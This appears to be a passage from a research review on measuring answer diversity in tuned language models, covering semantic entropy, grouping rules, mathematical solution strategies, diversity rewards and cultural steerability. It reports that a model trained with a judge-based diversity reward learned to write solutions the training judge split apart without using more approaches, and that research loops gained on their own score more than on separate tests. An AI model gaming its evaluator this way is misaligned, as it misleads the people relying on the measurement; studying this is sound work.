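Semantic entropy detects errors reasonably well. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 79% of the time. For ordinary entropy the figure was 69%, and guessing would give 50%.

### Knowledge or collapse, plurality or confusion

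A semantic entropy of zero means only that the sampled answers agree in meaning. The model may know the answer, or it may repeat the same mistake every time. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Qwen3-8B, an open model, answered 75.1% of these questions correctly on an English trivia set and 55.8% on a Chinese set of factual questions.

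Neither the correct answers nor the repeated mistakes show that the model has lost range. Zero semantic entropy is a sign of narrowing only if the reference model gave other answers worth keeping.

High values are just as ambiguous. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B about the function of the protein stard10, it named a different function each time. A model that gave a different sensible proposal for reducing traffic each time could have the same semantic entropy. Tuning therefore lowers the score whether it removes arbitrary errors or good answers, and it can raise the score by making a model confabulate more.

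### Liu's measurements on TruthfulQA

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often all of a tuned model's answers to a question fall into one group. Qwen3-14B answered 790 TruthfulQA questions ten times each, with at most 40 tokens per answer. Liu's main grouping rule compares spelling rather than meaning. It merges two answers if at least 40% of the distinct two-character sequences found in either answer appear in both. Under this rule, all ten answers fell into one group for 40% of the questions. When Liu grouped the answers by embedding, with a similarity threshold of 0.85, the figure was 79%.

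Liu's main concern is error detection, which fails on these questions because the entropy is zero whether the answer is right or wrong. Comparisons between training stages say more about range. Liu made them on 200 of the questions with the character rule:

| Model | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.158 |
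| Qwen3-14B, instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |
| Zephyr 7B line, base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.170 |
| Zephyr 7B line, after SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.024 |
| Zephyr 7B line, after DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.897 |
| Tülu 3 8B line, base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.209 |
| Tülu 3 8B line, after SFT | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.123 |
| Tülu 3 8B line, after DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.174 |

The change in Qwen3-14B is large, but no SFT-only checkpoint is public, so Liu couldn't divide it between stages. Liu blames DPO mainly because of the Zephyr line, where the share of questions with a single group rose most at that stage, from three questions after SFT to eight after DPO. But the average number of groups in that line fell by about 0.6 at each stage, which suggests that SFT contributed about as much as DPO. In the Tülu line, only one question ended with a single group, and the average number of groups rose after SFT.

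The Tülu result doesn't show that the model kept its range on other kinds of prompt, since DPO clearly reduced its embedding distance on the open-ended prompts that Fortier and colleagues used.

The loss in the Zephyr line could also be larger than the small changes suggest, because ten samples can't form more than ten groups and the base model was already close to that limit. If every question had the same number of equally common answers, an average of 9.28 groups would imply about 60 possible answers, and 8.01 would imply about 20. The number of possible answers could therefore fall by two thirds while the observed number of groups fell by only 14%. But under the character rule, many of these answers may be rewordings of each other. Liu reports that the Qwen base model's answers were meaningful rather than random, but ten nonsensical answers would also have produced high entropy.

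### Why token entropy can't stand in for range

Token entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, averaged over the positions in an answer. Liu computed it for the Zephyr line by having each model write one answer per question, choosing the most likely token at every step. Token entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO, which is 66% of the base model's value.

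Liu describes this as a decoupling, in which the model keeps most of its token entropy while its answers converge. Convergence here means that the share of questions whose answers all fall into one group rose from 0% to 4%. But the finished model kept 87% of the average entropy over the groups, so by that measure token entropy fell more than the variety of answers did.

Token entropy can be high when a model's answers all mean the same thing, and low when their meanings differ. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers and chooses between two equally likely synonyms at 50 positions, with every other token certain. Its token entropy is 0.35, but its semantic entropy is 0 because all its answers mean the same thing. Suppose another model begins its answers with "Yes" or "No", each with a probability of 50%, and every later token is certain. Its token entropy is only 0.007, but its semantic entropy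 is 0.69 because it gives two opposite answers equally often. Evidence that tuning preserved most of a model's token entropy therefore doesn't show that it preserved the range of answers.

### How the grouping rule changes the result

Liu also applied several grouping rules to Qwen3-14B's answers on 200 questions:

| Grouping rule | Questions with a single group |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity of at least 0.85 | 71.5% |
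| Character overlap of at least 40% | 28.5% |
| Mutual entailment, largest classifier | 9.0% |
| Mutual entailment, two smaller classifiers | 6.0% and 6.5% |

The contrast is even greater for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its answers formed a single group on 1.0% of 200 questions with the character rule, but on 78% or 92% of 50 questions with embeddings, depending on the embedding model.

The threshold also affects the result. For Qwen3-14B, raising the required embedding similarity from 0.70 to 0.95 lowered the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group from 95.5% to 18.0%. A developer could make the same answers look almost uniform or quite varied through the choice of rule and threshold.

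Answer length also affects the character rule. Liu raised the limit on Qwen3-14B's answers from 40 to 200 tokens on 50 questions, with no change to the model's weights. The share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8%, and average entropy rose from 0.68 to 1.93. Preference-tuned models often write more, so their entropy under this rule could rise for that reason alone.

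Both embedding models classed most of Mistral's answers as alike, but their group counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.033. Liu takes this as a sign that two independent methods reached the same conclusion. The correlation is low partly because most questions had only one group, which left little variation to compare. The low correlation would still be a problem for an auditor who wanted to know which questions had lost answers.

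Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that neither general embeddings nor entailment models make the right comparison. When they changed only the key fact in correct answers, such as replacing Paris with Madrid, a general embedding model still gave the contradictory pairs an average similarity of 0.91. That is above Liu's threshold of 0.85, so some of Liu's single groups may contain contradictory answers, although Liu used different embedding models. Entailment models made the opposite mistake, giving an average score of 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France.

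Farquhar and colleagues give an example of such excessive splitting. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups, and the score wrongly indicated a confabulation.

Hoche and colleagues trained an embedding model that reads each answer together with its question. The training moves correct answers closer together and moves correct and incorrect answers apart. Using this model in existing error-detection methods, with nothing else changed, improved performance in 120 of 126 comparisons. For semantic entropy, the chance that a wrong answer ranks as more uncertain than a right one rose from 61% to 73%.

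This is good evidence that the comparison rule matters for finding errors, but it doesn't make the new rule suitable for measuring range. The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but false for "Name a tree", where oak and willow are both correct. On open questions, a rule trained this way could merge the good alternatives that an audit is meant to count.

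### Relaxed semantic entropy as evidence of diversity

*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses a more lenient version of semantic entropy to argue that preference tuning can produce a diverse model. The model first writes a few keywords for its answer at a high temperature, then writes the answer at a lower one. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B on conversations with SFT and DPO, once with these keywords and once without, and compared the two models' average reward and diversity at various temperatures. At any given level of diversity, the model with keywords had the higher reward.

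They measured diversity with what they call relaxed semantic entropy. An LLM judge decides whether two answers are similar, because strict entailment would separate most long answers over minor details. The method links similar answers, treats each connected set as one group, and computes the entropy of the share of answers in each group.

The result supports the claim that the keywords made DPO models more diverse at the same reward. It doesn't show that either model kept the range it had before DPO, because the comparison is with ordinary DPO rather than an earlier checkpoint. In a separate test of model-written comments on news articles, the instruction-tuned models had clearly lower relaxed entropy than the base models.

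Even with an earlier checkpoint as the reference, the score would not show some losses. Under the judge's instructions, answers are similar if they largely convey the same meaning and sentiment. In the examples, differently worded apologies count as similar, and so do two different statements of an AI's limitations. Suppose a model used to decline a request in several ways, sometimes with an explanation and sometimes with a gentle change of subject, and tuning reduced these to one stock apology. If the judge had grouped all the earlier refusals together, the entropy would be zero before and after tuning. The score could also fail to show a loss of variety in the reasons a model gives for the same advice, or in how it frames that advice.

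Linking can also hide differences that the judge detects. Suppose four answers to the traffic question recommend a fuel tax and five recommend a charge for entering the city centre, which gives an entropy of 0.69. If a tenth answer recommends both, and the judge labels it similar to each of the others, all ten answers are linked into one cluster and the entropy drops to zero.

Incoherent answers can raise the score, because one of the judge's examples counts a string of random words as different from a normal reply. Plotting diversity against reward, as *Intent Factored Generation* does, offers some protection, since nonsense should get a low reward. Small samples also often miss rare answers, whatever the grouping rule.

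### Another quantity with the same name

Some work on reasoning uses "semantic entropy" for a different measure. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collect phrases of three to five words that steer a solution, such as "let's try a different approach", and compute the entropy of how often each occurs. They use it to track exploration during training. The entropy can rise because a model uses these phrases more evenly, even if every solution follows the same method to the same answer. A reported rise in "semantic entropy" is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer says whether the calculation counted answers or phrases.

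## Mathematics solutions: more phrasings, fewer strategies

A mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, so grouping solutions by answer puts all the correct ones together. These solutions can still differ in method, and a model that uses several methods has alternatives when one fails. Most studies of whether training preserves this variety use RLVR, which rewards correct answers rather than answers that people prefer.

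RLVR gives every correct solution the same reward, whereas people may prefer a short or familiar method to an equally correct alternative. We therefore can't use the size of a loss of diversity under RLVR to estimate how much preference tuning would remove. The evidence about diversity scores applies better to preference tuning, because a score that counts a new phrasing as a new method will do so whichever kind of training produced the texts.

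### What counts as a different approach

*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* defines approach-level diversity as variety in the strategies that correctly solve the same problem. Two solutions take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of these respects:

- the mathematical tools, such as algebra or geometry
- the way they set up the problem, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly
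- the viewpoint, such as geometry with or without coordinates

One problem is to find the length of an angle bisector in a triangle with sides of 9, 12 and 15. Of six solutions in which a Qwen3 model reached the correct final answer, four use a standard formula for the bisector, one uses Stewart's theorem and one uses the law of cosines. All six also use the angle bisector theorem to divide the side of length 9 into segments of 5 and 4, so they share a lot of text even when their methods differ. Two of the six put the triangle's right angle at the wrong corner.

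The researchers had two people judge 80 pairs of correct solutions, four pairs for each of 20 problems, and decide whether both solutions in a pair used the same approach. The two agreed on 80% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the rest. Agreement was 91% in intermediate algebra but only 67% in geometry and in counting and probability, so approaches are harder to compare in some fields than in others.

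Distance scores often contradicted these labels. In one case, two solutions based on the discriminant scored as further apart than two solutions that used different methods but similar notation. One cause is shared text, such as restated conditions and routine first steps. In the median problem, the average word of a correct solution appeared in 61% of all correct solutions. On problems with more overlap than this, a score based on two-word sequences and the cosine distance between embeddings were both much worse at separating approaches.

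The other cause is rewording. After small changes, such as writing y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, solutions with the same approach were further apart than the original solutions with different approaches. This comparison is lopsided because the researchers reworded only the same-approach pairs, but an audit would be lopsided in the same way if tuning had made a model's phrasing more varied.

### Telling two approaches from three

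For larger tests, the researchers had GPT-5.2 group the correct solutions to each problem by approach. This LLM judge agreed with the human labels on 85% of the 80 pairs. It disagreed on only 2 of the 64 pairs on which the two people agreed, but on 10 of the other 16, so it is reliable on clear cases but not on borderline ones.

The test also needs problems that allow several approaches. The researchers found 469 in the MATH training set with at least three approaches that a small model could carry out. About 33% of the MATH problems passed this filter, compared with 49% of problems in the harder OlympiadBench and only 9 of 1,319 in GSM8K. The filter rejects problems with very short solutions, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a fall in embedding distance on GSM8K, such as the one in Olmo 3, is probably weak evidence about strategies.

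The researchers then drew two sets of four correct solutions to the same problem, one with one more approach than the other. They recorded how often each score was higher for the set with more approaches, where guessing would be right half the time. The scores were two-word distance, self-BLEU (reversed so that higher means more diverse), embedding distance, the share of distinct equations, and a score that compares embeddings of individual reasoning steps. All of them did well at distinguishing one approach from two, but much less well at distinguishing two from three or three from four.

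For scores that average over pairs, some of this loss follows from arithmetic. Four solutions form six pairs, and the researchers spread the solutions as evenly as possible over the approaches:

| Comparison | Pairs that differ in approach, smaller range | Pairs that differ in approach, larger range |
|---|---|---|
| One approach or two | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Two approaches or three | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
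| Three approaches or four | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Adding a second approach changes four of the six pairs, while adding a third changes only one. A distance that depended only on approach would still rank every comparison correctly, but differences in wording can easily hide a change in a single pair. This matters for an audit because a tuned model is more likely to go from three approaches to two than to lose all its variety.

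On individual pairs, the cosine distance between embeddings was worse than two-word distance for all three models that supplied the solutions. Tevet and Berant had found that embedding distances were better than word counts for stories and replies. A score that works for one kind of text therefore needs to be tested again before anyone uses it on another.

### Rewarding variety in wording

To see how training affects a model's approaches, the researchers trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH problems with GRPO. They also tried methods that add a diversity bonus to the reward. DQO rewards the spread of the solutions' embeddings. One version of DIVER rewards low word overlap between solutions, and another rewards distinct equations.

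They measured coverage, the expected number of approaches in 16 correct solutions. If a model has M correct solutions to a problem and nᵢ of them use approach i, the estimate is

coverage = Σᵢ [ 1 − C(M − nᵢ, 16) / C(M, 16) ]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the probability that a random selection of 16 includes approach i. Fixing the number of correct solutions prevents higher accuracy from raising the count by itself. It also limits the comparison to problems that even the 3B base model solves fairly often.

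| Training | 3B accuracy | 3B coverage | 7B accuracy | 7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.2% | 2.302 | 19.1% | 1.956 |
| GRPO | 27.8% | 1.786 | 37.1% | 1.761 |
| DQO | 26.5% | 1.853 | 31.9% | 1.508 |
| DIVER, word overlap | 28.2% | 1.519 | 38.4% | 1.524 |
| DIVER, equations | 29.3% | 1.884 | 39.4% | 1.573 |

Accuracy is for a single attempt on OlympiadBench. Every trained model had lower coverage than its base model. When the researchers repeated the 3B training with three random seeds, all four methods had average coverage between 1.61 and 1.75, with no clear difference between GRPO and the diversity methods. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also gave every trained 3B model a lower count than the base model.

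DIVER nevertheless maintained the scores it rewarded. Between training steps 25 and 100, its word-based score rose, and 80.6% of the rise came from greater distances between solutions with the same approach. Spread within categories therefore made up for a loss between them. The distinct-equation score also rose mainly among solutions with the same approach. The researchers report no such breakdown for DQO, so the only evidence for that method is that rewarding embedding spread did not preserve approaches.

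The lost approaches can be useful. In a separate test, the researchers told models which approach to use and took a majority vote over 16 solutions. Using four approaches instead of one raised accuracy from 58.1% to 64.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 45.0% to 57.4% for a Llama model of similar size. The number of solutions and their average quality were the same, so the gain came from the mix of approaches.

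### Making the judge's count the reward

If rewarding varied wording produces varied wording, the obvious alternative is to reward varied approaches. The researchers had a second judge, a Qwen3.5 model, group the correct solutions during training. In the basic version, each solution in a group of n received a bonus of 1/√n, so a solution with a rare approach earned more. A smoothed version reduced the effect of small samples. The researchers then measured coverage with both the Qwen judge and GPT-5.2, which had played no part in the training:

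| Training of the 3B model | Coverage, training judge | Coverage, held-out judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, basic | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 1.786 | 1.499 |

With the basic reward, coverage fell by 18% according to the training judge and by 38% according to the held-out judge. An auditor who accepted a loss of up to 20% would pass this model using the training judge but fail it using the held-out judge. The results for the smoothed reward are even more misleading, because the training judge counts more approaches than after ordinary GRPO while the held-out judge counts fewer.

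The model evidently learned to write solutions that the Qwen judge would put in separate groups, without using more approaches. The experiment covers only one model size, but the risk applies to preference tuning too, since developers can add the same kind of bonus to a learned reward. A judge that agrees well with people on ordinary solutions may not do so on solutions that a model has learned to write for it.

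In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a better outcome from a similar reward. Their judge also groups solutions by strategy, and they give correct solutions in small groups more weight in training. They collected human solution methods for 20 competition problems and checked by hand which ones a model used in 32 attempts. The trained model covered as many methods as the starting model on 16 problems and more on the other 4. On one geometry problem, it covered all five known methods, up from two.

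Checking by hand against human methods avoids the problem of a model learning to satisfy its judge. But Hu and colleagues counted methods only in the correct attempts out of 32. A model that solves a hard problem more often has more chances to show a second method, so some of the improvement could come from higher accuracy. Their starting model had also been instruction-tuned, so the comparison can't show whether the trained model kept the original base model's range.

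### Why pass@k rises with accuracy

The same difficulty affects pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Researchers often treat it as a sign of diversity, because a model with several methods has a better chance of solving a hard problem eventually. But if a model is correct with probability P on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

and the formula contains nothing about how the correct solutions differ. As we saw earlier, a count of distinct correct solutions can also rise just because accuracy does. If a share q_c of the correct solutions is of type c, the expected number of types in k attempts is

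distinct@k = Σ [ 1 − (1 − P · q_c)^k ], over all types c

To remove the effect of P, *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* proposes a pairwise measure, the probability that two correct solutions are of different types:

pairwise diversity = 1 − Σ q_c²

Suppose a reference model is correct 20% of the time and splits its correct solutions equally between two types. After tuning, it is correct 90% of the time, but 90% of its correct solutions are of one type:

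| Score | Reference model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| pass@8 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| distinct@8 | 1.14 | 1.53 |
| distinct@8 minus pass@8 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| pairwise diversity | 0.50 | 0.18 |

The first three scores improve because the tuned model produces more correct solutions in eight attempts. Even the number of types beyond the first rises. Only the pairwise measure shows that the correct solutions have become more alike.

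An auditor estimates it as the share of pairs of correct solutions that differ in type. If four of five correct solutions share a type and the fifth has another, four of the ten pairs differ and the estimate is 0.4. The measure is undefined for a problem with fewer than two correct solutions, so a more accurate model may be scored on more problems. Auditors can avoid this by comparing the models only on problems where each has at least two correct solutions. Like mean pairwise distance in the traffic example, the measure gives rare solutions little weight.

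The paper applies the measure to a benchmark of five tasks, in which a program checks each answer and identifies its type. In the arithmetic puzzles and algebra, each type is a different way to reach the answer. In graph colouring and meal planning, each type is a different valid answer, and in the programming task, it is a different set of outputs. The results are therefore about the variety of correct solutions in general, and only partly about strategies.

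Qwen2.5-3B's pairwise diversity was lower after RLVR in 14 of 15 combinations of task and training method. Before RLVR, the model solved 73 of the 128 test problems in the programming task in more than one way. After one kind of RLVR, it did so for as few as 22.

High accuracy can also make pass@k useless for comparing range. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each, and all 1,024 answers were correct. Two answers to the same problem gave the same colouring 95.1% of the time. A model can therefore have a perfect pass@8 with very little variety in its answers. Without an earlier checkpoint to compare, this result doesn't show whether training caused the concentration.

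In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) found a similar discrepancy when a model translates questions into database queries. They identify a strategy from the query's structure, such as joining two tables or filtering one table with a nested query. On questions for which the base model had at least two correct strategies, only 34–39% of those strategies remained after training with MaxRL, which gives harder questions more weight, or with any of three other methods. Yet pass@128 was 73.6% for the base model and 73.7% after MaxRL, which a developer could cite as evidence that nothing was lost.

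This percentage probably overstates the loss, because even a second set of 128 samples from the base model would miss some of the model's rare strategies. An audit needs that second set as a baseline. Still, the method Moussa and colleagues propose kept 62% on the same questions, so sampling noise can't explain all the loss under MaxRL.

### Different edits with the same aim

Varied wording can also hide repetition when the model writing the text isn't being trained. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied automated research loops in *Beneath the Diff*. In these loops, a language model proposes changes to the code that trains or prompts another model. The loop runs the new code and keeps the change if a chosen score improves. The proposing model's weights stay fixed, but its proposals depend on earlier changes.

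He and colleagues measured how much the text of the 20 most recent accepted edits differed. In a loop for instruction tuning, this score stayed between 0.66 and 0.68. They also sorted the edits into nine categories by what each was meant to change, such as the optimiser. The entropy of these categories fell from 1.76 nats at step 30 to 1.18 at step 300, so the effective number of categories dropped from 5.8 to 3.3. Across four tasks, the number of clusters among the edits' stated aims fell by 50–70% over 500 steps.

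Some narrowing could be sensible, since a loop should concentrate on changes that work. But by step 300, gains on the score that guided the loop were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on separate tests. This doesn't prove that narrowing caused the poor transfer, because a loop can also exploit its own score with varied changes.

The ordinary loop had a final entropy of 1.18. A modified loop, which favoured neglected categories, rejected near-duplicates and occasionally checked a separate test, had a final entropy of 1.71. The text-diversity score, averaged over the tasks, was 0.66 for both, so a developer who tracked only that score couldn't have told which loop was still trying different kinds of change.

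### Training that keeps more strategies

RLVR doesn't have to remove as many strategies as ordinary GRPO does. Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, trace much of the loss to the small number of attempts per problem during training. A strategy that makes up 5% of attempts is absent from about 66% of groups of eight. Training then reinforces the correct strategies that did appear, so the missing one becomes rarer. To counter this, they store varied solutions from the base model and train on them again when the model starts to lose them.

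*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* describes another version of this remedy, which stores one example of each type of solution found during training and replays them all equally often. At three model sizes, training with replay gave higher accuracy and pairwise diversity, averaged over the five tasks, than the same training without it. Replay can only preserve types of solution that the model finds at least once.

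Several other methods produce more strategies than GRPO. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward uncertainty only among correct solutions. They compared eight correct solutions per method on each of 441 problems, so accuracy couldn't affect the count. Their method averaged 2.68 strategies per problem, against 2.31 for GRPO.

They grouped the solutions with embeddings, which had done poorly in the tests of approaches. But they removed the final answers first and set the distance threshold using human labels. On separate labelled pairs, 88% of the pairs the method grouped together shared a strategy, and it grouped together 84% of all the pairs that shared one. Embeddings can therefore be useful for finding strategies after this kind of calibration.

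The evidence for the other methods is less direct. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, report 6.8% more strategies than GRPO on a set of competition problems, according to an LLM judge. On one problem, their model used four strategies, while the base model and the GRPO model each used two, but they chose that problem as an illustration. *DyJR* (2026) also reports more strategies than GRPO on 50 problems, but its count includes incorrect attempts. It cautions that the result doesn't show that the trained model kept all of the base model's alternatives.

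Including incorrect attempts shows which methods a model still tries, even when it fails. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) points out that a model can lose a family of solutions either because it no longer starts them or because it starts them and makes mistakes. Counting only correct solutions doesn't distinguish these cases, but a model that still starts a method may need only better execution to recover it.

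A model can beat GRPO and still have lost some of its base model's range. Moussa and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they also measured the base model. Their method averaged 9.1 correct strategies in 128 attempts, against 6.2 for MaxRL, and the two had almost the same pass@128. They also tested questions with two valid readings, such as whether "employees of a department" includes former employees. Their model wrote correct queries for both readings on 27.0% of these questions, compared with 14.2% for the best of the other trained models and 37.0% for the base model.

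## Cultural values: a narrow default and a lost ability to take the other side

A model that always takes the same side on a neutral prompt may still be able to argue the other side when asked. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a disagreement and, during training, separately measured the range of views the models expressed by default and the range they could express when asked. Both ranges shrank, but not always together.

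### Training toward one side

The questions come from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each question has two reasonable answers, at opposite ends, or poles, of one of Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture. The dimensions cover attitudes to hierarchy, individualism, uncertainty, achievement versus care, long-term versus short-term goals, and indulgence versus restraint. For example, one question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

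For each dimension, Dierking and colleagues trained one copy of a model toward each pole, which makes twelve runs per model and setting. They applied SFT to Llama-3.1, Gemma-4 and GPT-4.1 mini, RLHF to Llama-3.1, and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. The models trained only on multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept back every question about work and family, and a third of the questions on other subjects, for three tests:

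- The default test asks the question neutrally and records which answer the model finds more likely.
- The steering test describes one pole and tells the model to answer accordingly, then does the same for the other pole. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both instructions.
- The recognition test describes a pole and asks which answer fits it. The model has to be right about both poles.

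A model that always picks the same answer gets 0% on steering and recognition, and one that guesses gets 25%.

Before SFT, Llama-3.1 followed both instructions on 88% of the held-out questions. Afterwards, it followed both on only 0.9% and favoured the trained side on almost every neutral prompt. On work and family, which the training data did not cover, it favoured the trained side on 99% of neutral prompts and followed both instructions on 1% of questions. The model had therefore learned a general leaning rather than answers to particular questions. The other two models showed the same pattern.

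These figures compare the probabilities of the letters A and B, so they are less meaningful for some trained models, which gave both letters a very low probability. But in the six runs where the two letters together still had at least 80% of the probability, steerability was at most 0.9%.

The loss was much milder when the models answered in their own words. An LLM judge rated these answers on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with one side. On neutral prompts, Llama-3.1's score moved from 4.00 to 6.09 toward the trained side. When the model was told to take the opposite side, its score dropped from 6.28 to 5.12, so it still leaned toward the side it was told to take. An auditor would conclude from multiple-choice questions alone that the model could no longer take the other side, but from free-form answers alone that it had only become weaker at doing so.

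### Weaker regularisation and dissenting raters

Lowering β, the weight of the KL penalty, made the default more one-sided in the RLHF runs. At β = 0.2, the models favoured the trained side on 52% of neutral prompts, about the same as before training. That share rose to 69% at β = 0.05 and 92% at β = 0.001. Multiple-choice steerability fell during training at every β, and faster when β was smaller.

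Free-form steerability varied with the length of training instead. After the full training, it averaged 4.31 at β = 0.1, lower than the 5.38 at β = 0.001. Yet at β = 0.1 the models favoured the trained side on only 57% of neutral prompts, mostly because they stayed with whichever side the base model preferred. The judge rejected about a third of the free-form answers at both settings as malformed, so training had damaged these models in other ways too. Still, a strong penalty evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its steerable range.

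Dierking and colleagues also reversed the preferred answer on a random 25% of the training questions to imitate dissenting raters. The reward models still learned the majority's position almost perfectly and applied it to new questions. At β = 0.001, the language models favoured the majority's side on 93% of neutral prompts, compared with 70% when 45% of the labels were reversed.

### Can't or won't?

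A model could fail to take the other side because it can't identify that side's answer, or because it can but doesn't follow the instruction. As steerability fell, so did recognition, which dropped from 76% to 11% for Llama-3.1 after SFT. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too. But the final models recognised both answers on 11% of questions and followed both instructions on 0.9%, so on some questions they could identify the other side's answer and still didn't choose it.

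The researchers then trained the final Llama-3.1 models only on recognising which answer fits a given pole. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%. The models still favoured the trained side on 90% of neutral prompts, though that share fell to 35% in the run trained toward short-term goals. In free-form answers, steerability averaged over both instructions reached 6.63, higher than before any training.

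This doesn't prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability. The prompts for the two tasks have similar wording, so training on one could help with the other directly. A model that has learned to pick the trained side in any multiple-choice question would also fail both tests, even if it still understood the opposing view. The free-form answers suggest that some of this happened.

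A smaller experiment with American survey questions also weakens the link. Dierking and colleagues trained models toward the majority position of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. On political questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training again helped, raising steerability to 66% while the default stayed at 90%. Whatever the mechanism, the models could regain the ability to take the other side with little further training, so "lost" here means that ordinary instructions no longer elicited it.

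### What neutral prompts leave out

Dierking and colleagues didn't compute distinct-n, embedding distance or any other standard diversity score, so the consequence for those scores is an inference from their results. Developers usually compute such scores from answers to neutral prompts. Those answers reflect only the default, and models with similar defaults differed enormously in steerability:

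| Model | Neutral prompts on which it favoured the trained side | Steerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 after SFT | 100% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1 after SFT and recognition training | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini after DPO, β = 0.05 | nearly all | under 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini after DPO, β = 2 | nearly all | over 80% |

A score on neutral prompts, high or low, therefore can't establish whether a model kept its steerable range. For example, a model could ignore instructions and pick one of two sides at random. Its answers to neutral prompts would be as varied as two viewpoints allow, but a user who asked for a particular side would get it only half the time.

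Running the same scores on prompts that request a viewpoint wouldn't solve this. If a user asks for the collectivist answer, a steerable model should give it every time, so low diversity of viewpoints is the desired result. The auditor has to check whether each answer matches the request. The auditor could instead pool the answers to opposite requests and measure how far apart they are, but this works only if the score detects differences in viewpoint.

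### Why embeddings struggle with stance

People who disagree about charging drivers may use almost the same words, and people who agree may talk about different things, such as air quality and the cost of buses. Embeddings put texts on the same subject close together, so a change of subject can move a text's embedding further than a change of side. Similarly, the general embedding model that Hoche and colleagues tested rated contradictory factual answers as very similar.

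A diversity score can rise even when a model stops arguing one side of a question. Suppose that two answers about charging drivers have a distance of 0.9 if only their arguments differ, 0.1 if only their stances differ, and 1 if both do. The reference model supports the charge in half its answers and opposes it in the other half. Half its arguments are about congestion and half are about cost. Its mean pairwise distance, including self-pairs, is 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.50. The tuned model always supports the charge, but its arguments are split equally among congestion, cost and air quality, so its score is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.60.

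Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, ran into the problem when they trained models to consider a question from several perspectives, such as those of different countries. They split each model's reasoning into one passage per perspective, embedded the passages and averaged over all pairs. They dropped this score because the embeddings were sensitive to wording and didn't fully capture differences of opinion. They report this from practical experience and give no error rate.

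Their replacement averages eight features of form, including the share of distinct words, the variation in sentence length and the mix of sentence types. Their own results show that it can't measure opinions either. The researchers used multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys, so they could count how many different options appeared in an output. They compared models after SFT with models that had also gone through reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. The form score was higher after reinforcement learning for all four models, but the average number of opinions fell from 1.91 to 1.73.

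"Correct" here means the most common answer in a given country, so part of the fall could reflect real agreement between countries. The form score can't show whether it does. When Wang and colleagues added that score to the reward, the number of opinions rose to 2.07, so form and opinion can also change together. Three doctoral students' diversity ratings of 240 outputs agreed closely with the form score, so a good match with general human ratings isn't enough to show that a score tracks viewpoints.

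In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) removes some irrelevant variation before computing the embeddings. The study tests ways to make simulated surveys and focus groups more varied. Seven chat models answered 100 real user questions, either with no assigned identity or as one of 20 people, whose descriptions ranged from a one-line occupation to a short life story. A language model then extracted every statement that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out plain facts, advice and remarks such as "As a teacher". In a hand check of 398 extracted statements, 98.2% were valid opinions.

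This prevents a discussion full of phrases like "I agree with your point" from looking different just because of its format. But it doesn't separate stance from subject. A simulated teacher may talk about schools and a simulated farmer about land, even if both take the same side. For DeepSeek, adding a one-line occupation raised mean pairwise distance from 0.598 to 0.666, and some of the increase may come from new subjects. Yao acknowledges that off-topic or implausible opinions could raise the scores.

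Counting clusters of statements also requires choosing a similarity threshold. For DeepSeek, the prompt with an occupation produced more clusters than the neutral prompt at a threshold of 0.60 (89 against 85), but fewer at 0.65 (107 against 114). The neutral prompt had produced more statements in total. When Yao drew equal numbers of statements at the 0.65 threshold, the prompt with an occupation again had more clusters (80 against 60).

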